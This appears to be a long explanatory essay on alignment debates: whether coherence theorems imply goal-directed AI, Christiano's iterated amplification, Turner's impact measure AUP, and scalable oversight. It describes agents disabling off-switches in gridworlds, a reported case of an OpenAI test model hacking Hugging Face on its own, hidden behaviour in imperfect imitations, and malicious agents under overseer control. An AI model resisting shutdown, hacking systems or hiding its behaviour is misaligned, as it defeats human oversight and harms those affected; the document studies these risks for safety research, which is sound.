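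He later described the theorem as a method of compression. With 10 possible outcomes, recording an agent's choice between every pair takes 45 comparisons. If the choices never go in circles, a ranking of the 10 is enough, and if the agent also obeys the axioms about gambles, 10 numbers cover every possible gamble. The theorem doesn't limit which numbers they are. He also considered an AI that can predict its world perfectly. Such an AI has no use for probabilities, so the theorem requires little more than choices that don't go in circles. He argued that it would be very odd if that alone could show that the AI will take over the world.

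### What Shah left standing

Shah distinguished the claim that intelligence alone lets people infer that an agent is goal-directed from the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. His post is only about the first, and he thought the second quite plausible. He also expected that an AI which explicitly represented a utility function and maximized it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple. Many of the usual worries therefore still apply, but they have to start from the assumption that the AI has goals. Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources already makes this assumption, since it defines an AI as a system with goals. The fear that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster also depends on it, because if U mistakenly gives a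 point to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the result is only a stubbed toe.

The distinction affects what developers can do about the danger. If mathematics forced every advanced AI to have goals, developers could only try to choose good ones, but if AI systems have goals because people build them that way, developers could build something else. The last part of the sequence looked at some alternatives, including systems that learn what people want within one domain, follow human norms while doing a task, or help people make decisions.

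Armstrong's result also applies to narrower learning. A system that takes instructions and corrections still has to assume something about how they relate to what people want, and Shah recommended identifying that assumption in every alignment proposal. But the system no longer has to get everything right in advance, because a mistaken guess about what someone wants does much less harm if that person can still correct it. Shah argued that any AI meant to produce good results over the long term needs continuing information from people to stay on course, and that developers can also train the people who supervise it.

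### The first replies

Daniel Filan, Shah's colleague at CHAI, reviewed the post for the 2018 Review and judged its main argument correct and important because it limits which arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI are valid. He was less sure of the title, because he counted the idea that a clever agent won't give away unlimited dollars for nothing as a coherence argument, and that idea does imply some goal-directedness. Shah answered that no theorem rules out such giving, because the agent might trust the recipient to spend the money better or value the recipient's happiness. Filan explained that he meant theorems that take "no unlimited giving" as an axiom. Such theorems would imply some goal-directedness, but only because the axiom already assumes a goal.

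Vanessa Kosoy was more critical in her review. She agreed that the theorems don't imply that an agent will have goals, but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky as saying they do. On her reading, Yudkowsky claimed only that expected utility maximization is the right way to model an agent if it is goal-directed. Shah replied in his own review that this hardly mattered, since Yudkowsky's talks and essays had led readers to believe the stronger claim. That is a fair defense of writing the post, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky made the stronger claim himself.

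Kosoy also doubted that people could do without goal-directed AI, because defending the world against a badly aligned system would take long and elaborate planning. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a planner with no tendency to seize resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model that people gave it, whereas a general planner has to build its own, and any good enough model will include the fact that resources are useful. Kosoy added that people who follow a plan they can't understand have become an extension of the machine. The Google Maps analogy seems too weak to support Shah's point. A planner might still find good plans for people to approve without pursuing any goal itself. Shah and Kosoy never settled whether such a system could compete with one that acts alone.

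By then Shah had moved some way toward Kosoy's position. While writing the sequence, he had doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding success, would lead to general AI. He now thought that more likely, and so thought goal-directed systems more likely too, though he found it unclear whether the method produces them.

Ronny Fernandez tried to restore the link between utility and goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He proposed calling a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. This definition excludes the twitching robot, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole universe and looks up U, and is far shorter. A chess program qualifies because an observer predicts it better by asking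 which move would help it win. Shah objected that many people also predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. Another reader objected that researchers would have to work out how a new AI design behaves before they could apply the definition, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives people.

### Grace's force toward goals

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gave the most developed reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace agreed that any behavior is logically compatible with maximizing some utility function, but argued that coherence arguments can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. Grace added that an agent that observers can describe as coherent may not be coherent internally.

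Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant might have wanted that series of purchases. More likely, it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently from one choice to the next. In that case, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Incoherent systems may also lose out to coherent ones.

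Grace then argued that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is very unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. Once it stops wasting balls, it will pursue them more effectively. She didn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and noted that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not affect a system with no preferences at all.

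In the first reply under Grace's post, Richard Ngo asked what these inner preferences are. Grace had defined them only in a footnote, roughly as a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. He said that health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, but nobody should design an artificial liver to have as many as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem showing doctors how to rank patients by health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed about ranking patients but maintained his objection to designing livers that way.

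Ngo's objection is a good argument against treating "utility maximizer" as a description of how a machine works, but it is weaker against the gym example. Nobody needs a theory of preferences to see that an assistant is wasting its user's money, or to expect the company that sells it to do something about that.

Shah told Grace that she had answered a claim he never made. He thought her argument worked if an agent already cares about fairly simple things. He disputed the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything, and doubted that an expert system or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about things in this sense. Once they had separated the two steps, they mostly agreed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, "given some minimal initial level of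 goal-directedness". Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested replacing "imply" in Shah's title with "entail", since "imply" can mean "make likely" in ordinary English, and the title now uses "entail".

In another exchange, Shah conceded that expected utility maximization has content for someone who knows how a system would behave in counterfactual situations. He thought this might justify changing the title to say only that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk, but it didn't change his conclusion.

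*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the part of the argument that Shah had accepted. It denies that any theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had. The main gap is completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even after someone cuts the Paris salary slightly. It might swap Paris for Rome and then Rome for the worse Paris job. It can avoid this loss without completing its ranking if it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. One commenter replied that the title was wrong and that the post needed a better case against completeness. If the post is right, the theorems alone do not establish even the empty conclusion that Shah allowed, that an advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximizer.

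### Yudkowsky's reply in 2026

Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post in 2026, after the argument had come up again on Twitter. He thought Shah had missed how the original argument works. Almost any reinforcement learning grades later outcomes, so it penalizes strategies that go in circles, much as evolution does. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate it. As evidence, he cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing had hacked the company on its own. Yudkowsky argued that real systems pursue results effectively enough to do this and aren't diverted by strange preferences about histories.

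A defender of Shah replied that the argument has two parts. The first gives a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to an AI, and the second shows that a very capable AI of that kind is dangerous. Shah had only said that the first part cannot be left out. The defender wrote that Yudkowsky's remarks about training are a good way to supply it, especially now that companies train models heavily on tasks with automatically checkable results. But those remarks are a claim about what developers do, which is not part of any theorem about coherent preferences.

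Another reader thought this defined coherence arguments too narrowly, since people use the term for a family of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's. The defender then described a class of teenagers who play a pretend stock market and care only about making the prices show funny numbers, so they pass up many easy profits. The other reader answered that they will soon run out of money and leave the market to coherent traders. That is probably true, but the pressure to be coherent comes from scoring traders by money, just as in training it comes from scoring outcomes.

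The defender is therefore right about the logic, and Yudkowsky's comment doesn't refute Shah's post. The defender and Yudkowsky still have similar expectations of AI systems trained in this way. The defender also strongly expects, by default, that powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks the lack of a proof leaves room for alignment research. *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* similarly argues that superintelligent AI will care only about consequences unless someone invents a technique to prevent it, and identifies this expectation as the source of many of Yudkowsky's other beliefs. A reader of that post objected that Yudkowsky had never written that all of an AI's preferences would be about future outcomes.

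## Two proposals for safer systems: iterated amplification and attainable utility preservation

If powerful AI systems will pursue outcomes by default, that behavior has to be made safe. Two proposals from 2018 started from opposite assumptions. Christiano hoped to train an AI that really tries to do what its operator wants. Turner assumed that the AI's goal would be at least slightly wrong, and looked for a penalty to limit the damage.

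### Christiano's training loop

Christiano used the first of the five parts of *Iterated Amplification* to describe the alignment problem. He defined alignment by what an AI is trying to do, so an assistant that books a noisy hotel because it misjudged its user's taste can still be aligned, while one that secretly favors hotels that pay it a commission is not. He wanted a method that works with ordinary machine learning, in case nobody discovers anything fundamentally new about intelligence before powerful AI arrives. He also wanted the safe system to be about as capable and cheap as an unsafe one, since competition would otherwise push developers to choose the unsafe one.

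Machine learning needs a training signal, some way to tell good answers from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who won, and a person can supply the correct labels for photographs. But nobody can reliably judge a plan for a national economy by looking at it, and waiting for the results would take years. Developers could train on something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but then the AI might learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

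Christiano's solution is to give the person some help:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and the loop starts again with the improved AI.

The first three steps are the amplification, and researchers call the fourth distillation.

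*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. With invented numbers, design A might cost $900 million to build and $10 million a year to maintain, and design B $700 million to build and $30 million a year to maintain. In the first round, the AI can give only the answers a person would give at a glance. The person asks copies of the AI which design is more useful and which costs less overall. They answer that the designs are equally useful and that B costs less, because it is $200 million cheaper to build, so the person picks B.

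In the same round of training, the person also answers "which design costs less overall?" by splitting it into building costs, yearly maintenance and years of service. Over 30 years, A costs $1.2 billion and B costs $1.6 billion, and developers train the AI on this answer too. In the second round, the person asks about the two designs again, and the improved AI immediately replies that A is $400 million cheaper over 30 years. The person now picks A, and the AI learns to recommend A without going through the steps. Along with the arithmetic, the AI is meant to learn the person's value judgments, which here are to count 30 years of costs and to give distant costs the same weight as immediate ones.

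DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. It searched ahead from each position and trained its neural network to predict the search's results, which made the next search better. But Go has an external standard of success, while in amplification the only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers. If everything works, the final AI approximates an enormous team of copies of that person, each able to delegate to others. Christiano argues by induction that the process is safe. It starts with a person whose intentions are good, and at each stage a team of the best AI systems so far supervises the training of one only slightly smarter.

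### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. In one, the AI saw a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. A short program stood in for the person. To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program asked where it would be after 6, asked where an item starting from there would be after 6 more, and then looked up one more shuffle. A second neural network learned to imitate the program, so the experimenters could use the program less often.

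The AI learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a network trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary network needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, because splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it. This would matter a great deal if an expert had to provide the examples.

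The experiment showed that the loop could be stable without an outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it did not test whether people can break down interesting real-world questions, because they had picked puzzles that a simple program could break down.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

Yudkowsky doubted that people could do this for the questions that matter most. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which he wrote in March 2018, includes Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which somebody who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. A large group of well-meaning workers who each see only a small piece of a problem might likewise carry out a calculation that none of them understands, and their good intentions would then have no influence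 on what it does.

He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. He suspected they could do it only by mechanically running some larger intelligent program, which would then need to be aligned.

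Christiano agreed that combining aligned agents doesn't guarantee an aligned system. But he thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. He hoped to build weak agents that were aligned, combine them without introducing misalignment, and repeat the process. He thought experiments should test whether thinking can be divided finely enough, using simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

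Yudkowsky's other worry was copying errors. He liked the idea that an exact imitation of a decent person would be just as decent, with no hidden extras, but exact imitation is very hard. It is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar can't tell from that player's. An inexact copy might pass every test of its work and still secretly do something else, like a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Since each AI learns from a team of earlier ones, small flaws could also build up. This happened harmlessly in the experiment, where accuracy fell slightly with each level of difficulty because every answer depended on several simpler ones. If an answer needs two others that are each right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, it will be right about 98 percent of the time.

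Christiano replied that he had never counted on perfect imitation. In each round, a smarter overseer would examine the weaker AI's reasoning as well as its answers, and other techniques would search for situations in which it might behave badly. He called both hard problems but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He stressed that the gap between overseer and trainee would always be small. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the experiment, guessed Yudkowsky would say that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that any learning method strong enough to produce the first aligned AI might already be strong enough to produce a dangerous optimizer inside it. This seems the more serious challenge to an argument by induction, because it means the first step might already be unsafe.

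Christiano invited criticism in *Prize for probable problems*, and paid the writer Wei Dai $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. He didn't think MIRI's program avoided these problems, and told Yudkowsky that work on tiling agents or logical uncertainty looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

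### Amplification after 2018

Two years later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) still listed iterated amplification among the main proposals for aligning machine learning systems. Christiano began to write about a successor, imitative generalization, and a reader of the sequence asked whether anybody was still pursuing the original. He answered that amplification remained a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had fully worked it out, and that he now saw limits on what it could achieve. An AI may know things that no series of human-sized questions will draw out. The number of subquestions the method can use also depends on how capable the AI is, because a long argument can contain a mistake that nobody can locate. Imitative generalization was meant to help, but he said it didn't handle every case either.

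By 2026, researchers grouped amplification with other methods of scalable oversight, in which weaker but trusted people or models supervise stronger ones. Overman and Bayati (2026) survey these methods in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and researchers have studied when this still works if the arguments contain flaws that are hard to find. Other researchers train models on feedback from AI that follows written principles, or have supervisors check each step of a model's reasoning. A 2025 study examined how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability gap between overseer and model. Overman and Bayati object that most of these methods have experimental support but no formal guarantees, and that researchers have concentrated on single answers more than on long sequences of actions.

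### From effects to abilities

Turner's proposal is about actions. He explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that designers might give an agent only part of a goal, such as crossing a room, and forget to mention that it shouldn't break anything on the way. Researchers call a penalty for such side effects an impact measure.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, published in September 2018, Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Painting a car pink hardly affects what else anyone can do, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves few resources for anything else. Gaining a lot of power also counts as impact, because it makes almost every goal easier to reach. Turner had first tried to define impact as "effects on the world". Under that definition, an agent that loses points for every effect has a reason to stop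 other people from changing anything, while one that loses points only for its own effects has a reason to get others to cause them instead.

The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's. For an action *a*, with ∅ for doing nothing, the basic formula is

Penalty(*a*) = Σ *w*(*u*) × |Q_u(*a*) − Q_u(∅)|.

Here *u* is one of a range of goals, *w*(*u*) is its weight, and Q_u(*a*) is the best score the agent could expect on that goal after taking action *a*. In the ideal version, the range includes every goal a computer program could express, with greater weight on shorter programs. The agent divides the penalty by an allowance of N "impact units" and subtracts the result from its ordinary utility, which runs from 0 to 1. One unit is the penalty for something trivial, such as making a single paperclip.

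In Turner's worked example, an agent can do nothing, knock over a bucket and paint the square beside it, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The example has four goals, each weighted 1/4, and the agent's own goal is a painted square. The table shows what the agent could still achieve after each choice.

| | Do nothing | Knock over the paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
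| Square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent not in closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty ÷ allowance of 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Utility from its own goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then stops. It has made one goal impossible, but the benefit is worth more than the penalty.

In another example, the agent thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a person will switch it off. Its three equally weighted goals are to be in the left, middle or right square. If it is switched off, it scores 0 on all of them, but if it disables the switch, it can score 1 on any of them. Disabling the switch therefore has a penalty of 0.95 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.95, or 1.9 after dividing by the allowance of 0.5. No plan can earn more than 1 point of utility, so the agent leaves the switch alone. This result depends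 on comparing each action with doing nothing, which leads to shutdown, so avoiding shutdown counts as a large gain in ability.

### Seven small worlds

Turner tried AUP in seven gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares.

| Test | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Sokoban | Reach a goal without pushing a block into a corner for good |
| Vase | Reach a goal without breaking a vase |
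| Beware of Dog | Reach a goal without running over a dog |
| Burning Building | Break an obstacle only if the building is on fire |
| Sushi | Reach a goal without stopping a person from eating sushi |
| Conveyor Belt | Save a vase from the belt and not put it back |
| Survival Incentive | Leave the off-switch working, even if shutdown comes before the goal |

An agent that planned ahead using a simulator did what Turner wanted in all seven. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off-switch, because it could compare its actions only with waiting for a single step. Turner mentioned having heard the criticism that such tests are like proving a machine's intelligence by showing that it can play tic-tac-toe. He accepted that the worlds were simple but thought they supported his basic premises.

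A follow-up paper used randomly generated goals, which contain no information about what people want. An early version reported 14 successes in 20 on Sokoban. Turner thought this was low and later confirmed that he had improved it. The revised paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), used 30 random goals by default and found that as few as five were enough. The planning agent passed all five of the paper's tests, and the learning agent failed only the off-switch test.

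The paper explains this failure using a goal that gives the agent a point for every step it stays on, with each later point worth slightly less. With the paper's usual settings, the goal is worth 250 points if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, since it can still disable the switch then. The learning agent therefore receives a penalty of 1, when the penalty should be about 250 because the real alternative is being shut down.

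### Shah, Krakovna and Armstrong

Shah praised the work but doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. He pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements by making the agent do nothing. He thought it would be hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work. Turner proposed starting with a very small allowance and raising it until the agent becomes useful. This was possible in the gridworlds, where, at some settings, the agent finished its task without side effects. Demski objected that people would be tempted to keep raising the allowance. Turner had no way to find the right level without bringing in human values, and he admitted that nobody would know what new plans a larger allowance permits until they tried it.

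Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind worried that penalizing gains in ability would push an agent toward worse solutions than safety requires. Her own measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent only for making situations harder to reach. Turner and colleagues answered with a version of AUP that ignored gains. It passed four of the five tests but disabled the off-switch, because staying on doesn't reduce any of the agent's abilities, which is a good reason to penalize gains. Krakovna also pointed out that a button in a gridworld could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or just an obstacle, which it should remove. The test result doesn't resolve this problem, and the formula treats both kinds of button the same way.

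In the discussion of the original post, Turner had asked how an agent could build a powerful helper without becoming more powerful itself and so incurring a penalty. Armstrong's objection described a way. The agent builds a second agent with the same goal and penalty, but the penalty still measures only the first agent's abilities. Suppose the first agent could have scored 0.6 on some other goal by doing nothing. The second agent can take over a factory, as long as it helps or hinders the first agent enough to keep that score at 0.6. The penalty is then |0.6 − 0.6| = 0. This is a version of the robust delegation problem from *Embedded Agency*, since a restriction on one agent doesn't automatically apply to the agents it builds.

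Turner's 2018 post includes a partial defense he called intent verification. The agent gets a penalty of 1.01 for any action that doesn't make its own goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. This is meant to rule out steps whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty. But building a capable helper does advance the agent's goal, so it isn't clear that the rule would apply to Armstrong's case.

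Other researchers doubted that AUP would work outside gridworlds. One wrote that a measure using random goals might mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Choosing goals that people care about would help, but would also bring back some of the difficulty of learning human values.

### Turner's later views

Turner criticized the post when he reviewed it for the 2018 Review, where it ranked low. He wrote that it had recorded his thinking at the time but hadn't communicated the main ideas well, and that he had spent much of the following year thinking about his mistakes in explaining it. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), written as TurnTrout, he started again from the question of why some events seem like a big deal, and this time he focused on power. An agent usually has a reason to harm people only because doing so makes it better able to achieve its own goal, so he proposed penalizing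 it for becoming better able to achieve that goal. This version doesn't need a list of other goals. His 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also included the work on AUP.

Turner later rejected part of the framework. In a note added to his website's copy of the 2018 post, he warned that the post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception. He now thinks that reward shapes a neural network during training, and that the resulting AI need not aim at reward. His theorems about off-switches apply to an agent that maximizes the modified utility function, but if he is right, training a network with that function might not produce such an agent.

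Overman and Bayati avoid this difficulty by applying a penalty when the system is already in use. They keep AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replace the abilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action whose scores differ greatly from the default's gets a large penalty. They also adjust the penalty's strength, λ, after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

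where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so one violation balances 19 safe actions. In their experiments, weaker overseers successfully restrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had deliberately made malicious, and violation rates stayed close to the target. The guarantee covers the average over a long run, and somebody has to be able to recognize each violation after it happens. It therefore offers little protection against a single irreversible disaster, which was a large part of the reason for wanting an impact measure.
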